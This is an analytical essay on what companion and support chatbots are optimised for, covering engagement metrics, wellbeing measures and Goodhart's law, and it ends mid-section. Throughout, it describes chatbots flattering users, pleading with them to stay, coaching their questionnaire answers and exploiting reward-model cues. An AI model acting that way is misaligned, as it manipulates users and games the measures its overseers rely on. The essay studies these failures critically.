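# What emotionally engaging AI should be optimized for when engagement and wellbeing diverge

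## Companion and support models, and how a signal becomes a target

A companion model is a chatbot that people use mainly for friendship, romance or company. A support model is a chatbot that people use to relieve distress or to treat a mental health problem. Both run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. Companies keep adjusting these chatbots after launch, and to do so they need something to measure, such as return visits, thumbs-up ratings or questionnaire answers. They cannot directly observe wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life is going for that person, so they rely on a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of something harder to measure. When a company trains or selects its models to increase a proxy, the proxy becomes the target. The choice of target matters because people may talk to a chatbot more and be no better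 off for it, or worse off.

Some products, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Talkie, are built for companionship. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are not, but people confide in them too. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a report from a Stanford workshop of academics, companies and civil society groups, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". Someone may ask for a recipe and later talk about their divorce with the same assistant. Companion and support use also overlap, because company usually gives a lonely person some relief.

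### How common the use is

In surveys from 2026, the share of people who use AI this way ranges from 4 percent to about a third. Much of the spread comes from whom the pollsters asked and how they worded the question.

The low figures come from the Pew Research Center. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that about half use chatbots. Ten percent of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship (*Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, 20 percent use them for support and 7 percent for companionship (*1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

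Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May, gives a much higher figure, classing 27 percent of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Its broad definition covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which is amusement. Two thirds of the group had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, but only a fifth had turned to one when lonely. That fifth is about 5 percent of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys differ more in their definitions than in the behavior they report.

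Elon University also asked the group which chatbots they had used. 83 percent had used ChatGPT, 64 percent Gemini and 8 percent Character.AI. The question covered use of any kind, so those who confided in a chatbot did not necessarily do so on ChatGPT. Still, if 20 percent turned to a chatbot when lonely and only 8 percent used Character.AI, most of those lonely users turned to a different chatbot. Rules or design standards that apply only to purpose-built companion apps would not cover them.

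More people use AI for support than for companionship, and the share rises with distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had gone to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health, as had almost half of users in severe psychological distress. Pew's 10 percent counts all adults, and would roughly double if it counted only chatbot users. The numbers are higher among young people. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The companion users were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not determine whether loneliness had led them to AI,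 whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both.

### From a signal to a trained model

A language model is first trained on a huge body of text and acquires a particular manner only in later training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order of that later training. The company first trains the model on examples of good replies, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The choice of scores and the weight on each shape how the model behaves.

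The scores start with data from people, and two papers from Meta show the process in unusual detail. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked two possible replies by how engaging they were. The team also collected data that users supplied without being asked, recording whether they wrote again within ten minutes of a reply and whether they reacted with a heart or a thumb.

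Nobody can annotate every reply a model might write, and no one can calculate how a small change to the model's internal numbers will affect visits next week. So the company trains a second model, a reward model, to predict the human response. For comparisons between two replies, Nie and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

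P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If the scores are equal, people should prefer A half the time. If A leads by one point, they should prefer it about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the annotators' choices. The reward model can then score replies that no person has seen.

Predicting a user's reaction to a single reply requires only a yes-or-no model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one for the heart emoji in Meta's general assistant. Users put a heart on roughly one message in a thousand, so the team assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained the model to estimate the chance that a reply would get one.

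Reinforcement learning then raises the predicted score. Han and colleagues combined the heart score with scores for helpfulness and safety. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and trained three versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how much each version could change. They then tested the versions on randomly chosen groups of real users. Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the smaller weight. With the larger weight they rose by 28 percent, from 0.1 percent of messages to 0.128 percent. The training changed every reply, not only the few that earned a heart. The tone became cheerier, with more exclamation marks, and the helpfulness score fell by 4 percent at the smaller weight and 16 percent at the larger. Although the team had set out to tune a general assistant, the largest increases in hearts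 among the most common kinds of conversation were in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

### Choosing which version ships

The last step is an A/B test, in which the company randomly assigns users to the current version or a new one and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10 percent of traffic and watched for seven days. They judged the result by engagement breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the total amount of use, averaged over those who used the product at all. Of eight versions they deployed after the public launch in July 2024, seven beat the version before them, and the best results were gains of 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new models caused the extra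 use. A seven-day test can't show whether the extra use lasts, and neither measure covers how users are doing.

Using an A/B test to choose which model to release is a way of optimizing. A company might train ten versions of a companion model purely on annotators' judgments of kindness and good sense, then ship whichever brings users back most often. If the ten versions' engagement scores follow a bell curve, the winner will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the ten (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores in a group). The next round of training starts from that winner. Such selection is a blunter tool than reinforcement learning because it can only pick from what training produced, whereas Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 update steps toward their scores. But it pushes models in the same direction, and does so with every release.

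A company can truthfully say that it does not train on engagement and still select for it when deciding which models to release. OpenAI says its release process includes checking thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in small A/B tests. It admits that good results of this kind persuaded it to launch the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

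The signal can also act less visibly, by influencing which examples a model trains on. Nie and colleagues found that models of user reactions were too easy to exploit as direct targets for reinforcement learning, and didn't use them that way. But they did use predictions of "will continue the conversation" and "will give a thumbs-up" to help rank candidate replies, and the top-ranked replies went into the training data for the next version. An engineer could correctly say that user behavior was not a reinforcement learning target in that system, even though it had helped determine the training data.

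A signal can also be used after training to choose among a chatbot's replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example at Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a reward model built from user interactions discarded the low-scoring ones before the user saw them. This required no change to the chatbot itself. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer, with a corresponding rise of more than 30 percent in retention, the share of users still active some days after starting.

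Choosing a feedback signal can bring engagement into the target, even when the signal is a user's judgment of a reply. Han and colleagues chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted retention. When a user's first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up. The researchers also proposed using their reward model, alongside other checks, to block any release that would lower the rate of hearts. Across ten model versions not trained on hearts, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts closely tracked the live rate (a correlation of 0.95).

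To find out what a chatbot's target is, then, one has to know the list of rewards, the instructions given to annotators, how the company filtered its training data, whether anything screens replies before they reach the user, and which metric the company used to decide on its last launch.

### One user, six signals

Take a hypothetical user, Dana, who lives alone and is lonely. She talks to a general assistant for about an hour every night, likes it, and often taps the thumbs-up. A year ago she saw friends twice a week; now she sees them perhaps twice a month. Most of this is common. In the group that Elon University surveyed, 38 percent sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone and 31 percent consider their chatbot a friend. It is less clear why Dana sees her friends less. The chatbot may have taken their place, which researchers call displacement. Or her friends may have moved away,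 had children and stopped calling, and the chatbot is helping her through a bad year.

Six kinds of signal are candidates for the target, and each would pick up something different about her.

Engagement is observed use: time, messages, sessions and return visits. Dana's engagement is close to the maximum, and it would be just as high whichever story about her friends is true.

Approval is a judgment of a reply or conversation made at the time, such as a thumbs-up. Her approval is also high, and it is sincere.

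Endorsement is a person's judgment, on later reflection, that the use was worth it. Nobody has asked Dana whether it was. She might say the chatbot got her through the winter, or that she wishes she had spent those evenings on the phone to her sister, and we can't tell which from her thumbs-up ratings.

Wellbeing scores come from standard questionnaires about things like loneliness or mood. Dana would probably score as lonely, but she was lonely before she began, so a single score cannot show whether the chatbot is harming her or helping a little. Finding out requires comparing her with similar people who did not use it.

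Program completion is the share of a planned course of sessions that a user finishes. It suits a support model with, say, eight weekly lessons on managing anxiety. It can't be measured for Dana because her nightly conversations have no planned end.

Conduct scores measure how well the model's behavior meets a written standard. The standard might cover whether the model flattered Dana or showed interest when she mentioned an old friend. A grader could assign these scores from the transcripts immediately, without waiting a year to see how she fares. But the chatbot could meet the standard perfectly while Dana's social circle kept shrinking.

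The company's usage data doesn't include a user's friendships. Suppose a new version of the assistant encourages her to accept a dinner invitation, and she goes and skips that night's chat. In a seven-day test that counts active days, her total drops from seven to six, or by 14 percent. If enough users did the same, the company would judge the new version a failure and keep the old one.

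## What wellbeing is and how it is measured

Whether Dana's nightly conversations are good for her depends partly on facts nobody has collected and partly on what "good for her" means. Philosophers usually sort theories of what is good for a person into three families, which Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective list theories. These theories agree about most lives, but companion models produce many of the cases where they disagree.

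### Three accounts of a good life

Hedonism holds that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, valued a pleasure by its duration and intensity. The theory is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The usual objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* discusses. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable. A user who feels loved by a companion model is in a milder version of the position of someone plugged into the machine.

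According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. The would-be novelist on the machine has not written a novel, so their desire to write one is unfulfilled. The encyclopedia traces the popularity of these theories to economics. Pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, so economists came to treat wellbeing as the satisfaction of preferences, and to infer preferences from people's choices. A company reasons the same way when it takes return visits as proof of value.

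Parfit argues against the simplest version, in which wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires. He imagines giving someone an addictive drug. The person wakes every morning with a very strong desire for an injection, and a free supply lets them satisfy it at once. The injection brings no pleasure, but missing it would be painful. On the simplest version, the addiction would make this person's life better, which Parfit finds implausible. He thinks it more plausible to count only global desires, which concern one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. Few people considering their lives this way would want to become addicts. A tally of Dana's sessions counts only her local desires on particular evenings. To learn about a global desire, someone would have to ask her whether she is glad of the place the chatbot has in her life.

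Objective list theories hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, rational activity and being a good parent, and his bad things include being deceived and manipulated. Critics call such lists elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Parfit ends with a compromise, in which wellbeing consists of having things like knowledge and mutual love while strongly wanting them. On this view, pleasure in the wrong things and friendship without joy would both be worth little.

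### Three users

Theories of wellbeing differ on how well life is going for a man who talks to a companion model every evening, feels happy and has no friends. A hedonist would say that his life is going well, though it might go better still with friends. For a desire theorist, the answer depends on what he wants. If he wants someone to care about him and wrongly believes that the chatbot does, his desire is unfulfilled even if he never finds out. If he knows exactly what he is talking to and has no wish for friends, a desire theorist has little to object to, except perhaps that he has never known the alternative. Most objective lists include friendship, so by their standards he lacks something important.

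That last verdict assumes that the chatbot is not a friend. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, argue that it can't be one. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, and software, in their view, has no good of its own for anyone to care about. They also report the opposing view of the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and the roboticist Kate Darling, who accept that robots do not care back but think one-sided affection can still make a valuable relationship, as it may with a pet. If Jecker and Darling are right, the chatbot gives the man part of the good of friendship, which Lott and Hasselberger think he lacks entirely.

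Suppose a widow spends an hour crying as she tells a support model, for the first time, about her husband's last weeks. The hour is painful, so a simple hedonist can approve of it only if it makes later hours better. A desire theorist can approve at once if the widow wanted to face what had happened. Parfit gives the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. An objective list theorist might add that the widow now understands something about her marriage. All three can call the conversation good for her, but it might well count as a failure if judged by a mood rating taken as she closed the app.

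A housebound woman with no other company would be alone without her chatbot. A hedonist would say she benefits if it makes her feel better, and a desire theorist would say she benefits if she wanted conversation, even though she still lacks the human company she wants. An objective list theorist can also count what she learns and how she uses her mind. Lott and Hasselberger warn that tools posing as friends may weaken people's capacity for friendship. That worry is weaker if she has no chance of making friends anyway. It is stronger if her health might improve enough for her to meet people, or if her nephew decides not to visit because she "has someone to talk to now".

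### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers who study chatbots mostly sidestep these disputes and use short standard questionnaires. The WHO-5 (WHO, 2024), a general wellbeing scale, has five statements, among them "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" and "I woke up feeling fresh and rested". People rate how much of the time each was true over the last two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). Adding the answers and multiplying by four gives a score from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 suggests poor wellbeing and is a reason to look further. *Perceived stress precedes declines in Well-being*, a study of hospital employees, treats a change of 10 points as clinically relevant. None of the five statements mentions other people, so the happy man with no friends could score 100.

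The PHQ-9 measures depression and also covers the last two weeks. People rate nine symptoms, including low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of self-harm, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). According to *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression. The GAD-7 uses the same ratings and two-week period for seven symptoms of anxiety, such as "Not being able to stop or control worrying" (Northern Health, *Generalized Anxiety Disorder Patient Health Questionnaire (GAD-7/PHQ-9)*, 2019). A high score on either is a reason to investigate, not a diagnosis. According to the PHQ manual, clinicians should rule out normal bereavement before they diagnose a depressive disorder, so the widow could score high even if nothing has gone wrong with her or the chatbot.

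The version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale that UCLA makes available has 16 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people who really understand me". Respondents rate how often they have felt that way, from never to often. The scale doesn't specify a period, so one person may answer about last week and another about the past ten years. Scores also change slowly. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found a correlation of 0.73 between answers a year apart.

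It is unclear what the scale should record for a chatbot user, because definitions of loneliness differ. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a survey from Japan, gives the theory behind the scale, which defines loneliness as the unpleasant experience people have when their relationships fall short in number or quality. By that definition, a chatbot that removes the unpleasant feeling removes the loneliness. Symons and Sanwoolu (2025), in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, define loneliness as unchosen isolation and the lack of goods that the person wants. By their definition, the housebound woman may still be lonely on an evening when she feels fine. The questionnaire can't settle the matter, because its item "I lack companionship" doesn't specify whether a chatbot counts as companionship.

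Mood ratings cover the shortest period of all. In the trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Those assigned to emotional topics marked on a grid how pleasant and how alert they felt just before and after each conversation. Subtracting the first rating from the second gives the change in mood over a chat of five to ten minutes.

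### Mood, life evaluation and social health

These instruments measure different things, and a company that reports "improved wellbeing" may mean any of them. Momentary mood is how someone feels now. A life evaluation is a judgment of one's life as a whole, such as a 0 to 10 rating of satisfaction with it. Social health covers whether people have others to see and call on, and whether they feel lonely. The WHO-5, PHQ and GAD fall between the first two, since respondents summarize two weeks of feelings and symptoms but don't judge their lives as a whole. Mood and life evaluation can differ sharply. New parents, for example, may be exhausted and irritable for most of the day and still say that life has never been better.

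A good mood after a chat is weak evidence of wellbeing over the longer run. Suppose an hour-long chat each night raises Dana's mood by 8 points on a 100-point scale, but only while it lasts. Her average over 16 waking hours rises by half a point. If the chat replaced a phone call that would have raised her mood by 10 points, her average is lower than with the call, even though her ratings rise from before to after every chat.

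Social health can also diverge from how people feel in general. Kirk and colleagues gave participants the WHO-5, four items from the PHQ and GAD, a short UCLA loneliness scale, and the Lubben-6, which asks about contact with relatives and friends. The 23 answers tended to go together in two clusters, one for emotional health and one for social health. The correlation between the two was 0.39, so each accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in the other. In their trial, warmer chatbots lifted mood in the moment but produced no detectable gain in emotional or social health after a month.

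Different theories of wellbeing support different measures. A hedonist would want mood sampled throughout the day, not just around conversations with the AI. A life evaluation comes closer to measuring what Parfit calls global desires, which concern one's life as a whole. A measure of friendships corresponds roughly to one item on an objective list of goods. A company that uses only one questionnaire therefore favors one theory over the others, even if it doesn't intend to.

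### Why the scores are hard to train on

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply. Hearts in Meta's assistant were attached to particular replies, but a WHO-5 score isn't. If the chatbot sends Dana 30 replies a night and she fills in the questionnaire every two weeks, she gives one score for 420 replies. If that score rises by 8 points, the cause may be a single remark that got her to ring her sister, the general tone of the conversations, or a new manager at work.

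Wellbeing is also slow to measure. Each WHO-5 answer covers two weeks, twice the length of Meta's seven-day tests. Changes in friendships take even longer to appear, and the company may have replaced the model several times by then.

Questionnaire scores are also noisy. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth* cites a correlation of 0.84 between repeated PHQ-9 answers, which is good for a questionnaire. If people's real condition had not changed in between, the typical error in one score is the square root of 1 − 0.84, or 0.4 standard deviations. A before-and-after change contains two such errors, so it is typically off by about 0.57 standard deviations. A chatbot's effect on one person over two weeks is probably much smaller than that, so a model trained on individual changes would learn mostly from measurement error.

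Many users will never answer a wellbeing questionnaire. Those who do may differ from the rest, particularly if people who are doing badly ignore it or have already stopped using the product. A company could train a reward model to predict questionnaire scores from conversations, much as Meta's researchers predicted heart reactions. But that model would learn from the same few, noisy answers, and its predictions would be another proxy for wellbeing.

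### How many people a test needs

Noise matters less when the aim is to compare two versions of a chatbot, because errors tend to cancel out in the average of a large group. How large depends on the effect one hopes to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance (the study's power) of detecting a difference that is real. For two equal groups, with the true difference d measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each is roughly

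n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

A test needs fewer participants if they answer the same questions before it begins and at the end. Much of the spread in final scores comes from differences that existed before the test, and the analysis can subtract the part that the first scores predict. If the correlation between first and last scores is r, the required number of participants is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

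| True difference | People per group | With baseline scores (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 174 | 89 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 800 |
| 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 2,220 |

In their trial, Kirk and colleagues compared about 1,000 people who discussed emotional topics with about 1,000 who discussed politics. After adjusting for baseline scores, they estimated the difference in emotional health with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Without that adjustment, the margin for groups of that size would have been about 0.09.

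The bottom row of the table matters because 0.06 standard deviations is about the benefit that researchers have found when they pay people to leave Facebook. If WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size is 1.2 points, far below the 10 that count as clinically relevant. An average loss that small can still matter, because it could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that one user in ten has lost 12 points and the others nothing. A careful test would also count how many people got much worse, since the average is the same in both cases.

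A company with a popular assistant can recruit enough survey respondents. If 2 percent of users answer, it has to invite 157,000 people to fill two groups of 1,570, a small fraction of its traffic. A support app with 20,000 users could not fill them. Even with enough respondents, random assignment protects the comparison only if the same sorts of people answer in both groups. For example, a version that drives unhappy users away before the survey arrives will appear better for wellbeing than it is.

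### Using the scales anyway

Despite these faults, the questionnaires cover the rest of the user's life, which usage data leaves out. Their scores also agree reasonably well. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial with people leaving psychiatric hospital, cites a correlation of −0.73 between the WHO-5 and the PHQ-9. People who report more good days tend to report fewer symptoms, though the two scales share hardly any wording. PHQ-9 scores also fall when patients get better, which is why clinicians use the scale to follow treatment.

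The philosophical disagreement is less of an obstacle to measurement than it may seem. The theories disagree about the happy man with no friends, but hardly anyone thinks that weeks of hopelessness and broken sleep are good for a person. The scales are therefore better at detecting harm than at confirming that a life is going well. They are also useful even if they are hard to use in training, since a company can use a score to decide whether to release a model without using it to reward replies.

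The more serious objection is that people's answers may change once something depends on them. Suppose a company trains a companion model by rewarding it for high WHO-5 scores. The model might learn to remark, the evening before the questionnaire, that the user has seemed much calmer lately. The next morning, the user has to remember how often they have felt calm in the last two weeks, and the friendly remark could raise the user's answer even if they respond honestly. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score.

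An outside group can easily email the questionnaire on dates withheld from the chatbot and keep the answers out of training. This would not stop a model from influencing the answers by congratulating everyone on their progress every day. Checking answers against behavior helps more. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and those who did had also reported more sadness at parting. Dana might similarly count how often she saw friends that month. She would probably have to report the count herself, so coaching could affect it too, but it is harder to convince someone that she went to a dinner that never took place than that she had a calm fortnight.

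## How a proxy can mislead a training process

A chatbot that coaches people before a questionnaire is a new example of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

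Goodhart's law doesn't specify whether optimizing a flawed measure will only waste effort or also do harm. It also doesn't specify why the measure fails, and different causes need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, all of which assume that the goal stays fixed. With companion and support models the goal can change too, so a slightly different division is more useful. A company may mistake a difference between users for an effect of its model. It may select versions of the model that score well for reasons other than benefit to users. Its proxy may omit something users need, which training then sacrifices. Finally, the chatbot may change what its users want, which leaves the company without a fixed standard to judge it by.

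### Differences between users and effects of the model

Suppose a company finds that daily users of its companion model average 65 on the WHO-5 wellbeing index and occasional users average 55. A steady routine could explain the gap, because people who have one may both sleep well and open the app at the same time every evening. Statisticians call it confounding when a third factor produces both of the things being measured. The company may overlook this and conclude that daily use is good for people. If routine explains the gap, a new version that increases daily use by sending more notifications will not give users a steady routine or raise their scores, and it may make them sleep less.

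Confounding can also make a helpful chatbot look harmful. If lonely people use it most, heavy users could be lonelier than everyone else even if it helped every one of them.

Han and colleagues argue for training on hearts partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. But enthusiastic people may simply do more of both. The correlation does not establish that a model trained to get more hearts will keep people using it longer, let alone that they will be better off for staying.

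A reward model can pick up the same sort of misleading cue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far, gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length. Training on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, people who are already fond of their chatbot invite pet names, so a reward model for companionship might learn that pet names go with happy conversations. A chatbot trained on its scores might then use pet names with everyone, which would irritate many people and make few happier.

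An A/B test removes confounding when comparing engagement between versions. It does not show whether the extra engagement benefited anyone, and the correlation between engagement and wellbeing among users can't show that either.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced the same gap. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many of the trials that change medical practice directly measure how patients feel, function or survive. These trials are expensive because they need many patients and long follow-up. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner or costs less to observe, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

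The best-known failure of a surrogate involved irregular heartbeats. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors had drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats a drug had already suppressed, so treatment had worked in all of them by the surrogate's standard, and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 treated patients (8.3 percent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The drugs also increased deaths from arrhythmia, with 43 in the treated group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators had stopped this part of the trial early because of the deaths.

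Statisticians call this pattern the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A change to a chatbot can raise a proxy for wellbeing while lowering wellbeing itself, even when the proxy predicts wellbeing perfectly among users of the same version. Suppose that on the old version, a user's wellbeing score is always 50 plus twice the number of days they were active that week, and on the new version it is always 40 plus twice that number. If the new version raises average activity from three days to five, average wellbeing falls from 56 to 50.

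In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard that would exclude such cases. According to *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, Prentice wanted a test for any effect of the treatment on the surrogate to serve equally as a test for any effect on the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture everything the treatment does to the outcome. If T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the second requirement is roughly

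P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing their treatment doesn't improve your prediction of the outcome. For a chatbot, Z is the version, S is engagement and T might be wellbeing six months later. Two users with equal engagement must then have the same expected wellbeing, whichever version they used. In the example above, their expected wellbeing differs by ten points. It could easily differ in reality too, since one version may bring users back by helping them plan their week and another by pleading with them when they try to leave.

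*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the ideal case as one in which the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. The pleading version also affects wellbeing through guilt, which a count of visits doesn't capture. Even without a second route, the paradox can arise if the treatment changes the surrogate in people who don't benefit from that change. For example, an extra conversation a week might help most users, but a new version might add conversations mainly for those who already talk until three in the morning.

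*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, which reviews methods of this kind, calls Prentice's requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard". *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can satisfy them without any causal link to the outcome. A company also can't run the test without measuring wellbeing, which it hoped to avoid. The requirement is still useful for finding the weak point in an argument for a proxy. The surrogate index, a method that combines several early signals to predict a later outcome, relies on a version of it.

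### Selecting for the wrong part of the score

Even if a company could measure engagement with no error and no confounding, choosing versions of its AI by engagement could still go wrong, because engagement has more than one source. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but a team that picks the tallest people it can find will miss many of the best players.

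Suppose each version of a companion model has a benefit V and a habit-forming pull N, which brings people back without doing them any good. Engagement is their sum, P = V + N. Across the versions a company might produce, both V and N follow bell curves centered on zero, so zero means average. V has a standard deviation of 1 and N has a standard deviation of 2, so versions differ more in pull than in benefit.

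If the company could see V and picked the top 1 percent, their average benefit would be 2.67. Instead it picks the top 1 percent by P. With bell curves, each extra point of P goes with Cov(V, P) / Var(P) extra points of V on average, where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The top 1 percent average 2.67 standard deviations of P, so

average V of those picked = 2.67 × Cov(V, P) / SD(P)

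If ρ is the correlation between V and N, then Cov(V, P) = 1 + 2ρ and SD(P) = √(5 + 4ρ).

When benefit and pull are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the average benefit is 2.67 / √5, or 1.19. Users still gain, but they get less than half of the benefit they could have had, and four fifths of the extra engagement comes from pull. If ρ is −0.6, the covariance is −0.2 and the average benefit is −0.33. The selected versions are worse for people than a version picked at random, even though their engagement is far above average.

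| Correlation of benefit and pull (ρ) | Average engagement of the top 1% | Average benefit of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.96 | 1.19 |
| −0.3 | 5.20 | 0.55 |
| −0.5 | 4.62 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 4.30 | −0.33 |
| −0.8 | 3.58 | −1.19 |

Selection does harm when Cov(V, P) is negative. For any two standard deviations σ(V) and σ(N), the covariance is σ(V)² + ρσ(V)σ(N), which is negative when

ρ < −σ(V) / σ(N)

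In this example the threshold is −0.5. If pull varied five times as much as benefit, a correlation below −0.2 would be enough for selection to backfire. If pull varied less than benefit, the threshold would be below −1, so selection could not backfire, because no correlation can be that low. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze that safer case. They assume that the goal varies more than the gap between goal and proxy, and find that the goal keeps rising as selection gets stronger, although the proxy becomes less and less informative about the goal among the top scorers. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

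Whether engagement and wellbeing are positively or negatively correlated in real companion models is an empirical question. A negative correlation is plausible, since a model that helps someone rebuild a friendship also gives them less reason to come back. But the correlation could also be positive, since a model that remembers what people tell it may be both more useful and harder to stop using.

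A company can learn little about this from its past releases. With ρ at −0.6, the correlation between benefit and engagement across versions is only −0.12. Even with a perfect measure of benefit, detecting it by the usual statistical conventions would take about 500 versions. Nie and colleagues deployed eight after their public launch. The company can far more easily measure how the version it is about to release affects wellbeing.

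Bell curves also make extreme values very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a weak Goodhart effect when the gap between proxy and goal follows a bell curve. When the gap has a heavier tail than the goal, so that enormous gaps are more common than enormous benefits, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers. For instance, most chatbots might have a modest pull, while a few keep some people talking all night. A search for the highest engagement would find those few, even if engagement and benefit rose together among ordinary versions.

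### What the proxy leaves out

Benefit has several parts, and a proxy usually covers only some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. Each attribute has a minimum value, and because resources are limited, past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy rewards some attributes and omits at least one, and an optimizer maximizes the proxy.

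"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the process of optimizing a proxy settles anywhere, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the optimizer could lower it a little, use the freed resources for something the proxy rewards, and get a higher score.

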